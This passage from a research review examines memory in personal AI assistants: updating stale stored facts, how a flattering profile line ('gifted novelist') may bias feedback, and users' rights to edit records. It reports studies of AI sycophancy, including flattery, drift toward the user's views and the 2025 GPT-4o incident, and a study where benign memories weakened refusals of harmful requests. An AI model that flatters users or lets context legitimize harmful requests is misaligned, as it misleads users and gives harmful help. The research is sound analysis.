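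2. The model predicts which other areas a move could affect, such as transport and weather, and collects the old entries there. It adds a few from the rest of the record in case the prediction missed something.
3. For each old entry, the model decides whether to keep it, archive it as stale, replace it, or mark the slot as unknown.

"Unknown" suits Dana's cycling entry.

With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, CUPMem raised the overall STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. When asked directly, it recognised that the old state no longer held in 91% of scenarios where both remarks concerned the same thing, and in 89% where the connection was indirect. On ordinary requests, such as a commute plan for the week, it acted on the new state only 32% and 43% of the time, respectively. Such requests don't mention what changed, so the system probably has less information for finding the relevant entries.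 The small model may also contribute, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% without a memory system.

CUPMem cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem. Its slots are also fixed in advance, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits it to certain kinds of fact.

### Keeping the reason with the belief

CUPMem has to work out from scratch what each change might affect. The alternative is to store what each fact depends on. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a program that did this, which he called a truth maintenance system. It records a justification for each belief and labels the belief "in" or "out". When a premise becomes "out", the program follows the justifications and relabels every belief that has lost its support. A belief with a second valid justification stays "in". Johan de Kleer's 1986 version records the sets of assumptions under which each belief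 holds, so a program could keep beliefs about Dana's life in Seattle alongside beliefs about a possible life in Austin.

Removing a belief is different from believing its opposite. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points to this distinction in AGM, the theory of belief revision, which calls removing a belief without asserting its negation "contraction." Correcting the belief about Dana's cycling requires a contraction.

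Doyle's program received its justifications as input, whereas a personal model has to infer the links from conversation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as truth maintenance for memories in ordinary language, but they have annotators supply the links instead of inferring them. Even then, the benefit to the final answers was uncertain. Across 300 questions, the system made 3 errors when it followed the links and 11 when it did not, and the difference was not statistically significant.

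### Strict, weak and absent dependence

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, try to recover the links between stored facts. Their system, StateGraph, looks for pairs that might be connected, using cues such as a shared task, a plan based on an earlier fact, or words like "because" and "so we can". For each pair, a language model judges whether the dependent fact would still hold if the premise no longer did and all the other evidence stayed the same.

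- If it would not, the dependence is **strict**.
- If the premise contributes, but without it the fact would become undetermined or still have other support, the dependence is **weak**.
- If the premise makes no difference, there is **no dependence**, however closely related the two facts are.

*TRACE* (2026) gives an example of the last case. A later conversation about train travel does not invalidate an existing itinerary, though changing the destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination.

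When a premise fails, StateGraph searches for independent support before it changes anything. The support must be current and sufficient on its own, and it cannot come from the dependent fact or the chain that failed. If StateGraph finds such support, the dependent fact stays current. Otherwise, it marks a strictly dependent fact as stale, or lists it for recalculation if the system derived it from the premise. It marks a weakly dependent fact as uncertain and does not propagate the change further.

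Invalidating everything that the links can reach would be simpler, but it would discard many facts that still hold. Suppose Dana chose her Seattle doctor because of her address, and her assistant learned about her peanut allergy from that doctor's letter. A system that followed every link would drop the allergy entry because she had moved. In StateGraph, the link between her address and her doctor would probably be weak, since people sometimes keep a doctor after moving, so the cascade would end before it reached the letter.

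### Dana's move, fact by fact

Dana's old address becomes a historical entry, so the assistant can still say where she started her novel. StateGraph's rules could then treat four other entries like this:

| Stored entry | Would it survive if she no longer lived in Seattle? | Dependence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her time zone is Pacific | No, the assistant inferred it from her address | Strict | Recalculate from Austin: Central |
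| She cycles to work | Perhaps | Weak | Uncertain, so ask before relying on it |
| She is allergic to peanuts | Yes | None | No change |
| The assistant will confirm her booked visit to a Seattle dentist | No, the plan assumed she would be in town | Strict, for a planned action | Hold the confirmation and ask whether to cancel |

The booking exists until somebody cancels it, but the plan to attend has lost its basis. If Dana's record also contains a flight to Seattle that week to see her sister, the plan has independent support and the assistant should confirm the visit as usual.

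Independent support can also mislead. If nobody has changed Dana's calendar from Pacific time, the system may accept the calendar as separate evidence and keep the wrong time zone. The wording of an entry matters too. If Dana had said that she cycles "because the office is ten minutes away", the model might judge the dependence strict and mark the commute as stale.

### How well StateGraph follows a chain

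To test the system, Wang and colleagues wrote 50 cases, which they call StateChangeBench. In one, the delivery address for an order changes. The courier label depends on the address (depth 1), the estimated arrival depends on the label (depth 2), and a queued email announcing the arrival depends on the estimate (depth 3). A gift note in the same order should stay as it is. The depth scores below are F1 scores, which fall when a system misses a fact it should retire or retires one it should keep.

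| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more | Valid facts wrongly retired | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 20.8 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 31.4% | 3,500 |
| Full history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 12.1% | 6,000 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6% | 90,600 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2% | 12,500 |

StateGraph's lead over CUPMem grows from 6.9 points at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 3 or more, and StateGraph uses about a seventh as many tokens. The links account for most of its success on long chains. Without the step that follows these links, its score at depth 3 or more falls to 17.9.

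However, the evidence is weak. Only ten cases have a depth of 3 or more, and the researchers wrote the cases and reimplemented CUPMem themselves. They ran no significance tests and lost the record of how many times they ran each system. On STALE, which another group designed, StateGraph scored 52.0% and their version of CUPMem scored 51.7%. STALE does not test long chains, so this result doesn't contradict the others, but it suggests that StateGraph's advantage is small for the one-step changes that probably make up most of a user's corrections.

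Finding the links is the weakest part. StateGraph proposed only 62.5% of the links annotators had marked. The same language model proposes the links, tests them and looks for independent support, so one misunderstanding can pass through all three steps.

### Recording the reason while it is in view

A system is more likely to find the link between a conclusion and its basis if it looks when it reaches the conclusion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, observe that the basis is usually in view at that point, but the conclusion is long out of view by the time its basis fails. They studied agents that publish software packages and similar items. Approval of a package may depend on a component, which in turn depends on a signing key. If the key is later revoked, the notice mentions only the key.

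Their system, Tether, stores each approval with the exact items it depends on. It acts at lookup, the second of the three points. Before the agent reads an approval, the software follows the stored links through the whole memory and presents the approval as unsettled if anything along the way has failed. With ordinary memory, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because something they relied on had failed, compared with 0.3% with Tether. Tether's figure rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when the dependencies came up in a different session from the approval.

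If Dana says she chose Dr Lee because the practice is around the corner, the assistant should store the reason with the name. Otherwise, a year later, nothing in the entry "Dana's dentist is Dr Lee" would connect him to her address. But people don't give reasons for most of what they mention, and a system like Tether can do little about entries stored without them.

### Noticing a change and working out the new value

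After an entry is marked as out of date, the memories and answers that depend on it still need to be corrected. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these two steps separately, using invented people with a year of emails, calendar entries and other records. In one kind of edit they tested, the user redefines a term and no record changes. For example, Dana might decide that a "close friend" is someone she has seen three times in the past month instead of once, and her assistant's list of close friends would then be wrong.

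After such redefinitions, a memory system that never detected the change gave the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. A system that detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5 9B to work out the new values got 6.7% right. With the same detection but ordinary code to calculate the values, it got 100% right. Detecting changes therefore helped only when the system could also recalculate the values reliably.

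This was mainly a problem for values that summarise many records. When simple facts changed, such as an employer or a home city, the model worked out the new value almost as well as the code did, so Dana's time zone should be easy to update. For her list of close friends, the assistant would do better to write a short program and run it on her calendar. A much stronger model can also work out the new values by reading every relevant record. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of the changed values right this way, using up to 44,000 tokens each time.

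MemShift also shows a limitation of stored links, which can point only to records that existed when the system wrote the entry. Dana's list of close friends, for example, depends partly on future meetings, which it can't link to yet. When Xu and colleagues set the memory to check only the records that the model had cited, it missed 16.9% of the changed items after ordinary updates, mostly because new records had become relevant.

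### Checking the draft against what has changed

CUPMem's results on ordinary requests show that a correct record doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In August, *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) introduced StateAuditor, which therefore checks the answer itself before the user sees it.

Listing the assumptions in a draft and comparing each one with the user's record often fails, because a plan can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. If Dana asks for weekend ideas and the draft suggests a ferry trip and a walk around Green Lake, it assumes that she lives in Seattle but never mentions the city. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this method caught the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and in every answer to a question with a false premise, but in only 38% of answers to ordinary requests.

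StateAuditor builds a timeline of what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits the current value of each changed fact. A language model then proposes changes, such as Seattle to Austin, and quotes the record for both the old and new values. Ordinary code confirms that both quotations appear in the record and that the one for the new value is more recent, but it cannot check whether the new fact replaces the old one. If a change passes, another model call rewrites the draft and can also mention the correction. If the record is inconclusive, the assistant answers and then asks the user.

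These are the scores on all 400 STALE scenarios, averaged over direct and indirect changes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts.

| Version | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without a check | 45.3% | 17.0% | 56.3% | 39.5% |
| Earlier version of StateAuditor | 73.5% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 68.6% |
| StateAuditor | 71.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |

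Most of the improvement comes from checking drafts against changed facts, which the earlier version already did. The step with matched quotations added the last 5 points, mainly on ordinary requests. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without that step, scored 69.2%, so extra computing does not explain the gain. The scores are not comparable with CUPMem's because CUPMem used a much weaker model.

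The benefit was less clear on other tests. StateAuditor did not significantly improve accuracy on a harder set of 120 scenarios that Claude wrote. On questions adapted from HorizonBench, the benchmark of changing preferences, it raised accuracy from 30.8% to 45.8%, but a version without the quotation step reached 41.7%. The check also adds about five seconds to an answer.

### Discarding facts that still hold

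Every repair in this section can also remove something true. StateGraph wrongly retired 5.2% of valid facts. That share rose to 25.0% when the researchers made it mark every dependent fact it reached as stale, and to 21.0% when they removed only the search for independent support. Even at 5.2%, a fact would have a 41% chance of being wrongly retired at some point in ten corrections, if each correction carried that risk independently. The true risk for most of Dana's entries should be lower, because the benchmark deliberately includes valid facts that look as if they should change.

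When a correction wrongly deletes a stored fact, the loss is permanent. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested a reimplementation of ERASE, which finds the five stored facts closest to a new statement and has a language model keep, rewrite or delete each one. When GLM-4.6 made the decisions, the search returned the current fact first for 95.3% of questions. The smaller Qwen2.5 14B deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement had not mentioned, and the search no longer returned any version of 13.3% of the facts in the test.

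Old values can stay in memory without ending up in answers. In another of Murshed's tests, two memory systems returned the same top result for every question, and that result was the current fact 98.9% of the time. One system also returned older versions alongside the current one on nearly every question, while the other never did. Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly from the unmixed results and 32.7% from the mixed ones. When each entry showed its year, it scored 98.3% with both systems. Dates show which version of Dana's address is current, but not that her commute depended on the old one.

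Rechecking everything after each change is safer than deleting, but it takes more checks. In the software-publishing test, discarding every approval after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks. Many facts about Dana can be checked only by asking her, which could become tiresome. In its full form, StateAuditor rewrote 80% of answers in conversations where nothing relevant had changed, mostly to add a question, and AI judges rated between 56% and 94% of these questions unnecessary. When Sun and He let it make repairs but not ask questions, it rewrote only 3% of such answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE.

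Dana's assistant should still ask about her cycling entry and her dental appointment, so turning off all questions would be a mistake. A better rule would weigh the harm of each error. Wrongly keeping "cycles to work" would give her a useless bike route, while wrongly dropping her peanut allergy could put her in hospital. The assistant could therefore mark her commute as uncertain without telling her and ask about it only when she wants directions, but it would need her confirmation before dropping any entry about her health.

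## Measuring what a flattering self-description does to answers

Dana's third edit changed "beginning novelist" to "gifted novelist" in her profile. No other entry depends on those words the way her time zone depends on her city, so a system that follows dependencies would find nothing else to update. But the new words could still change the assistant's answers directly, even when her talent is irrelevant to the question.

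### How one line can affect every answer

A user's profile is part of every prompt, so the model receives the description "gifted novelist" whether Dana asks about a chapter, a tax return or a rash.

The words could raise the model's opinion of the chapter in two ways. The model might treat them as evidence about the work, so that an abrupt ending looks deliberate. It might also treat them as a clue to what Dana would like to hear, a habit that training can encourage. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, note that earlier research attributes sycophancy mostly to training on human ratings, because raters sometimes reward deference over accuracy.

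In ordinary sycophancy, the user states a view and the model goes along with it. A stored statement can have the same effect on neutral questions in every later conversation, even months afterward. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested this with factual questions, asked either alone or after a remembered false belief, such as the user's school having taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. With these memories, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The memory came just before the question, so it was probably a stronger cue than one line in a long profile.

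### Agreement and perspective

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, the model gives overly agreeable or flattering answers that reflect the user's positive self-image. In perspective sycophancy, it reflects the user's viewpoint too closely, often without endorsing it.

Suppose Dana skips her sister's birthday to finish a chapter and asks whether that was wrong. An assistant that finds no fault with her, when most people would, shows agreement sycophancy. Now suppose her record includes her distrust of literary agents, and she asks how publishing works. An assistant that presents agents mainly as an obstacle shows perspective sycophancy, even if it never tells her she is right.

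"Gifted novelist" mostly encourages the first kind, because it flatters Dana but states no opinion. The second kind is harder to identify, since adapting an explanation to someone's outlook is a normal part of personalization. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when this adaptation becomes excessive is a value judgement.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Most earlier tests of sycophancy used a single question with no history. Jain and colleagues instead asked 38 American college students to use a study chatbot, GPT-4.1 Mini, for two weeks in place of their usual assistant. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

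To measure agreement, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had blamed the writer. They rewrote each story as a question that a student might ask, ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a language model had generated from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

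| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

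The largest increase, reported as "+45%", is in percentage points, so Gemini's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. The figure is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from a regression that allows the effect to differ for men and for liberals. Strictly, it is the estimate for the eight of 38 students who were neither. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the effect may well have been similar for the other students.

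The researchers supplied the short profile together with an instruction to personalize the answer, and they suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. That could explain why the profile increased flattery more than a long history did. Two other results are consistent with this suggestion. The researchers found no detectable link between agreement and how well the model understood the student's personality. Some models also became more agreeable after reading randomly chosen conversations unrelated to the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

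Agreement rose with almost any context, but perspective sycophancy rose only when the model could infer the user's views accurately. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Adding their conversations as context made no significant difference on average. When students rated the model's guess about their views "very accurate", the explanations moved towards those views by about a quarter to half a point.

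### Separating the profile from retrieved memory

A real assistant may use both a profile and passages retrieved from past chats. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called PRISK to separate the effects of the two in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They ran 13 models with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memory, and with both. The profile covered ten attributes, such as age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The memories were invented conversations on related subjects that contained nothing useful for answering the question.

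PRISK has three scores, and 100 is the best result on each:

- **Irrelevant personalization.** A language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 for needless references to the user, and the researchers convert the grade to a scale from 0 to 100. In one bad answer, the model compares GDP to crime statistics because the user is a retired police officer.
- **Narrowed options.** For open-ended requests for advice, the researchers pooled the suggestions that a model gave to many different users and marked which ones would be useful to each user. The score is the percentage of those useful suggestions that the answer includes.
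- **Sycophancy.** A language model grades how far the answer has moved towards the user's preferences, compared with a general answer. The researchers convert this grade in the same way as the first.

These are the averages for the 13 models:

| Score | No user information | Profile | Retrieved memory | Both | Drop from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalization | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 | 45.9 |
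| Narrowed options | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 | 61.7 |

The paper reports the drops as percentages, but they are points on these scales. The drop of 61.7 means that the average grade fell by about two and a half steps on the five-step scale, not that 61.7% of answers became sycophantic. The drop of 41.7 means that the average answer went from including 81% of the useful suggestions to including 40%. A user may still be better served by five well-chosen suggestions than by fifteen.

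The profile caused most of the worsening in all three scores. The sycophancy score also reflects something besides user information, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49 without any.

In one follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in the profile, and 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. In another, they took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different sets of user information. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three-quarters of the users got a sycophantic answer, while only 5.5% depended on a few particular users. The content of a profile therefore seems to determine which way an answer leans, but many questions produce a lean with most profiles. If that holds for Dana, her old description may have been inflating the assistant's praise too.

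Asking the model to think first about whether it needed the user information helped only partly. It nearly eliminated needless references in several models, but GPT-5.4-mini's sycophancy score (higher is better) rose only from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 when it had no user information. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested including only memories that closely matched the question. Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

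### When harmless memories weaken refusals

Information about a user can also change the purpose a model infers for a request. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, sent harmful requests to five models, with and without harmless memories of a user's hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems supplied the memories, and an automatic detector counted the answers that gave usable help.

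Every combination of model and memory system gave harmful answers more often than the same model without memories. The smallest relative increase was 15.8%, from 23.1% to 26.8%, for GPT-4o mini with the memory system Mem0. The largest was 243.7%, from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent. The models without memories had the same instructions to act as a personal assistant, so those instructions can't explain the difference, though they might in the study by Jain and colleagues.

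Memories did the most harm when their subject matched the request. Adding conversations about money trouble, for example, mainly weakened refusals of harmful financial requests. Guo and colleagues call this "intent legitimation", because the memory supplies an innocent reason for asking. The word "gifted" probably wouldn't have this effect, but "novelist" might, since fiction is a plausible reason for asking about almost anything.

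### What OpenAI said about memory and GPT-4o

Memory also played a minor role in the best-known case of sycophancy in a consumer assistant. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

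A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on the update, which combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said it had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad increase.

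That is a weaker claim than the results from Jain and colleagues or PRISK suggest. It is also OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company admits that its checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its general tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

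### From any profile to a flattering one

None of these studies replaced an accurate self-description with a flattering one and measured whether the model's verdict on the same work changed. We can only infer the effect of "gifted novelist" from research on profiles in general and from experiments on claimed skill, and the results of those experiments conflict.

A user's claimed expertise makes very little difference when a question has one correct answer. Seo and colleagues gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, sometimes with a right or wrong opinion from the user. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert in the subject, an expert in something else or no expert at all. It fell much further, from 57% to 28%, when the user presented a wrong answer as one the model shared ("We think the answer is..."). *When Truth Is Overridden*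 (2025) found a similarly small effect of expertise. Models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, but describing the user's level as beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4 points for any model.

The quality of a chapter is much more open to dispute. Seo and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference may explain why some earlier studies, which included debatable questions, found that authority had a stronger effect.

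The closest experiment to Dana's case is in *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), where four models commented on the same 600 essays by eighth-grade students. In one version of the prompt, the student "exceeds academic standards", and in another the student "does not meet" them. The models gave supposedly weak students more corrections of spelling and grammar, and supposedly strong ones more praise and more suggestions for developing their arguments.

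The researchers then counted words typical of the feedback to weak students, such as "unclear", "vague" and "should". These made up 10.6% of the relevant words when the prompt gave no description. The share rose by 2.4 percentage points for students described as weak and fell by 4.3 for those described as strong, so the favourable description had the larger effect. Across the study, such descriptions often had about ten times as much effect on the wording as the real characteristics of the student or the essay.

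This is good evidence that a description can change feedback on identical work. But the models were old (the newest was Llama 3.3 70B), the prompts addressed them as teachers, and the study counted words without asking the models for grades. The results also give a reason to doubt that "gifted" would simply produce more praise. Students described as unmotivated got enthusiastic encouragement, while motivated and high-achieving students more often got direct criticism. A model might likewise hold a novelist described as gifted to a higher standard.

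Pulipaka and colleagues come closest to testing a stored self-image. Across 18 models, the average failure rate was 94.9% on questions where the user seeks confirmation of how she sees herself, and 92.0% on questions where her stored memories describe her as an expert. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. They also counted a case as a failure if at least one of three answers was bad. If failures were independent, a model that gave bad answers 63% of the time would have a failure rate of about 95% by that count.

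Based on the evidence, I think "gifted" would barely affect factual answers but would probably change the wording of feedback. Whether it would change the verdict is uncertain.

### A profile-swap test

The tester can settle this by having the assistant judge the same manuscript several times, changing only the profile. She needs three versions: no profile, "beginning novelist" and "gifted novelist". A fourth that says only "novelist" would show whether mentioning the occupation matters.

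The question has to specify the standard for judging the chapter. If the tester asks "How good is this chapter?", the model might reasonably grade a beginner as a beginner. "Is this chapter ready to send to a literary agent?" has the same right answer whoever wrote it. The tester should ask for a yes or no, a score out of 10 and a list of the problems to fix first. She should also plant a flaw in some chapters, such as a character who knows something they couldn't have learned, because a model could keep its score steady and still stop mentioning the flaw.

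Answers vary even when the prompt is identical, so a one-point difference between two answers means little. The tester should collect perhaps ten answers for each combination of chapter and profile, starting a new conversation for every answer. She also needs a range of chapters, because even a thousand answers about one chapter would show only how the model treats that chapter. With 20 chapters and three profiles, ten answers per combination would make 600 in total.

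For each chapter, the main comparison subtracts the average score under "beginning novelist" from the average under "gifted novelist". Suppose the 20 differences average 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error is 0.9/√20, or about 0.2, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0. This would mean that the description raises scores, though perhaps not by much.

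The scores with no profile help explain a difference, as these invented averages show:

| No profile | "Beginning novelist" | "Gifted novelist" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | The description doesn't affect the score |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | The flattering description raises it |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | Any profile makes the model more generous |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | The model is lenient with beginners |
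| 5 | 5 | 4 | The model expects more of gifted writers |

In the third case, comparing only the two descriptions would miss the problem. In the fourth, Dana's edit would make the scores more accurate, even though the description is no better supported than before.

The assistant may reasonably explain more to a beginner, so the tester should compare the verdicts and the problems found, not the length or vocabulary of the answers. As in the test of Dana's request for encouragement, whoever compares the lists of problems shouldn't know which version produced them. The tester can also ask a tax question to check for effects outside fiction.

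### What sycophantic answers do to people

If the assistant overpraises Dana's chapter, she might send it out too early. Sycophantic answers may also affect how people treat others. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* that sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites two later studies, by Blandfort and colleagues and by Rabby and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers changed people's moral decisions even when the models' output described the reasoning as neutral.

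An assistant's influence can outlast the conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgements affected those judgements for two weeks. It also cites a study in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later made decisions alone. This could matter to Dana, whose opinion of her own writing might rise with the assistant's opinion of it.

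Rahman and colleagues' experiment shows that an assistant can influence people's values without flattering them or recommending anything. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for three people facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where a partner doesn't want to live. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending a choice or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's circle of values.

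The researchers measured how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with the group that only read, people shifted towards personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had nearly disappeared.

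The conversations also took several minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift. No model had a profile of the participant, so the experiment can't show what effect a flattering profile would have.

The result suggests a problem for a personal model that records its user's values. If Dana discusses a job offer with her assistant and then moves ambition up her list of priorities, the edit may preserve a preference that would have faded by her next task. She also might not realize that the conversation influenced her. Participants' ratings of the AI, including how much they liked and trusted it, did not significantly predict how far their values moved. The assistant could ask her about the change again a few days later, in a conversation about something else.

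## Letting users edit their record without losing accuracy

Dana's assistant, not Dana, wrote "beginning novelist", perhaps after she asked what a literary agent does. Assistants also seem to write most entries in real records without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the histories of 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the users. Of these memories, 84 (4%) followed a message with a command such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without any command that the researchers' keyword search could detect. GPT-4o classified 52% of the memories as describing the user's mental life. Most of these were wishes and goals, but one recorded a fear of failure in career decisions.

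Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, not the share of memories that are true. That history also included earlier memories, so one mistaken entry could seem to support the next. In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories outright or in other words, that 14% were reasonable inferences, and that 9% had weak or no support. For example, a request for "bands like Nirvana" led to the memory "User likes Nirvana."

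Some of the 9% came from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. But taken at face value, the figures work out to about 32 memories per person, three of them doubtful. The data predate the memory system OpenAI announced in June 2026, so current rates may differ.

### The case for letting users change anything

The record describes Dana and affects the answers she gets, but she never agreed to its wording. Gaertner (2026) makes this point in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, about Google's demonstration of a memory-import tool. Nobody wrote the imported text, which describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories.

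Privacy is the simplest reason to let users edit their records freely. In the study of ChatGPT memories, 35% of participants had health information in their records. Users shouldn't have to explain why they want such an entry deleted, because the explanation would probably reveal more than the entry did.

People also change, and they may want to stop being treated as who they used to be. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points out that human autobiographical memory reorganises around a person's current goals and self-image, while companies often organise their records around sales and retention. It proposes that an assistant's memory should serve the user's goals and include controls that let her revise it.

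To refuse the word "gifted", the company would have to judge Dana's talent itself, probably using the same kind of model that made the doubtful inferences. Refusing would also achieve little, since Dana can open every conversation by saying that she is gifted.

### What the law counts as inaccurate

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have a company correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. They can also have missing information added, for example by providing a statement of their own.

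Accuracy depends on what the data are for. The EU's Court of Justice explained this in a 2017 ruling under the law that preceded the GDPR. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, had brought the case after failing an exam. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that the right of rectification did not let him correct his wrong answers afterwards, because they accurately recorded what he had known on the day. The record would have been inaccurate if, for example, somebody had mixed up his script with another candidate's.

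By that reasoning, "lives in Seattle" became inaccurate when Dana moved. "Beginning novelist" is accurate if it means she is writing her first novel, but open to challenge if it means she writes badly, which is an opinion. Under the British regulator's guidance, a record should make clear when something is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. "Dana describes herself as a gifted novelist" does this, and it is true whether or not she is gifted.

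The right to rectification obliges a company to correct errors, but it doesn't stop the company from letting users change other things. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a separate right to erasure, which has conditions and exceptions but doesn't require them to show that the data are wrong. Dana lives in Texas, where the GDPR would not normally protect her, but a state law in force since 2024 also lets consumers correct inaccuracies.

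### What a curated record can lose

A record can mislead even if every line in it is true. Suppose Dana's record contains ten readers' reactions to her novel, four favourable and six unfavourable. She deletes three of the unfavourable ones because they are painful to read. The share of favourable reactions rises from 40% to 57%, and an assistant that consults the record when advising her whether to approach literary agents will be too optimistic.

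A user who deletes a memory may never find out that the deletion led to a worse answer. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) describes this problem for memories that a system has stopped retrieving. The user can't see the error because she never sees the answer that the missing memory would have produced. The same is true of a memory she deleted. She might remember deleting it, but she is unlikely to connect the deletion with bad advice she gets months later.

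How much this matters depends on whether the assistant has another way to learn what the entry said. With the novel, it usually does, because Dana can paste in the chapter. But if she deletes "drinks more than she means to" and later asks about a new medicine, the assistant can't learn about her drinking from the question. I would therefore worry more about a quiet deletion than about the flattering edit, even though the flattering edit looks worse.

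These side effects justify telling the user, when she deletes something, what kind of advice has relied on it, but they don't justify refusing the deletion. They also justify having the assistant ask about alcohol when the medicine comes up, as a pharmacist would, rather than assume she doesn't drink because her record doesn't mention it.

### How well people know themselves

Letting users edit their record freely can make it less accurate, because people often misjudge themselves. A 2014 review by Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and their measured performance. If both follow a bell curve, about 59% of the people whose self-ratings are in the top half belong there, compared with 50% if they had guessed.

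The errors also tend to be in the person's own favour. Psychologists call the motive to see oneself favourably self-enhancement, and one sign of it is that most people rate themselves above average. A 2020 meta-analysis by Zell and others, covering more than 950,000 participants, found that this effect is large and robust.

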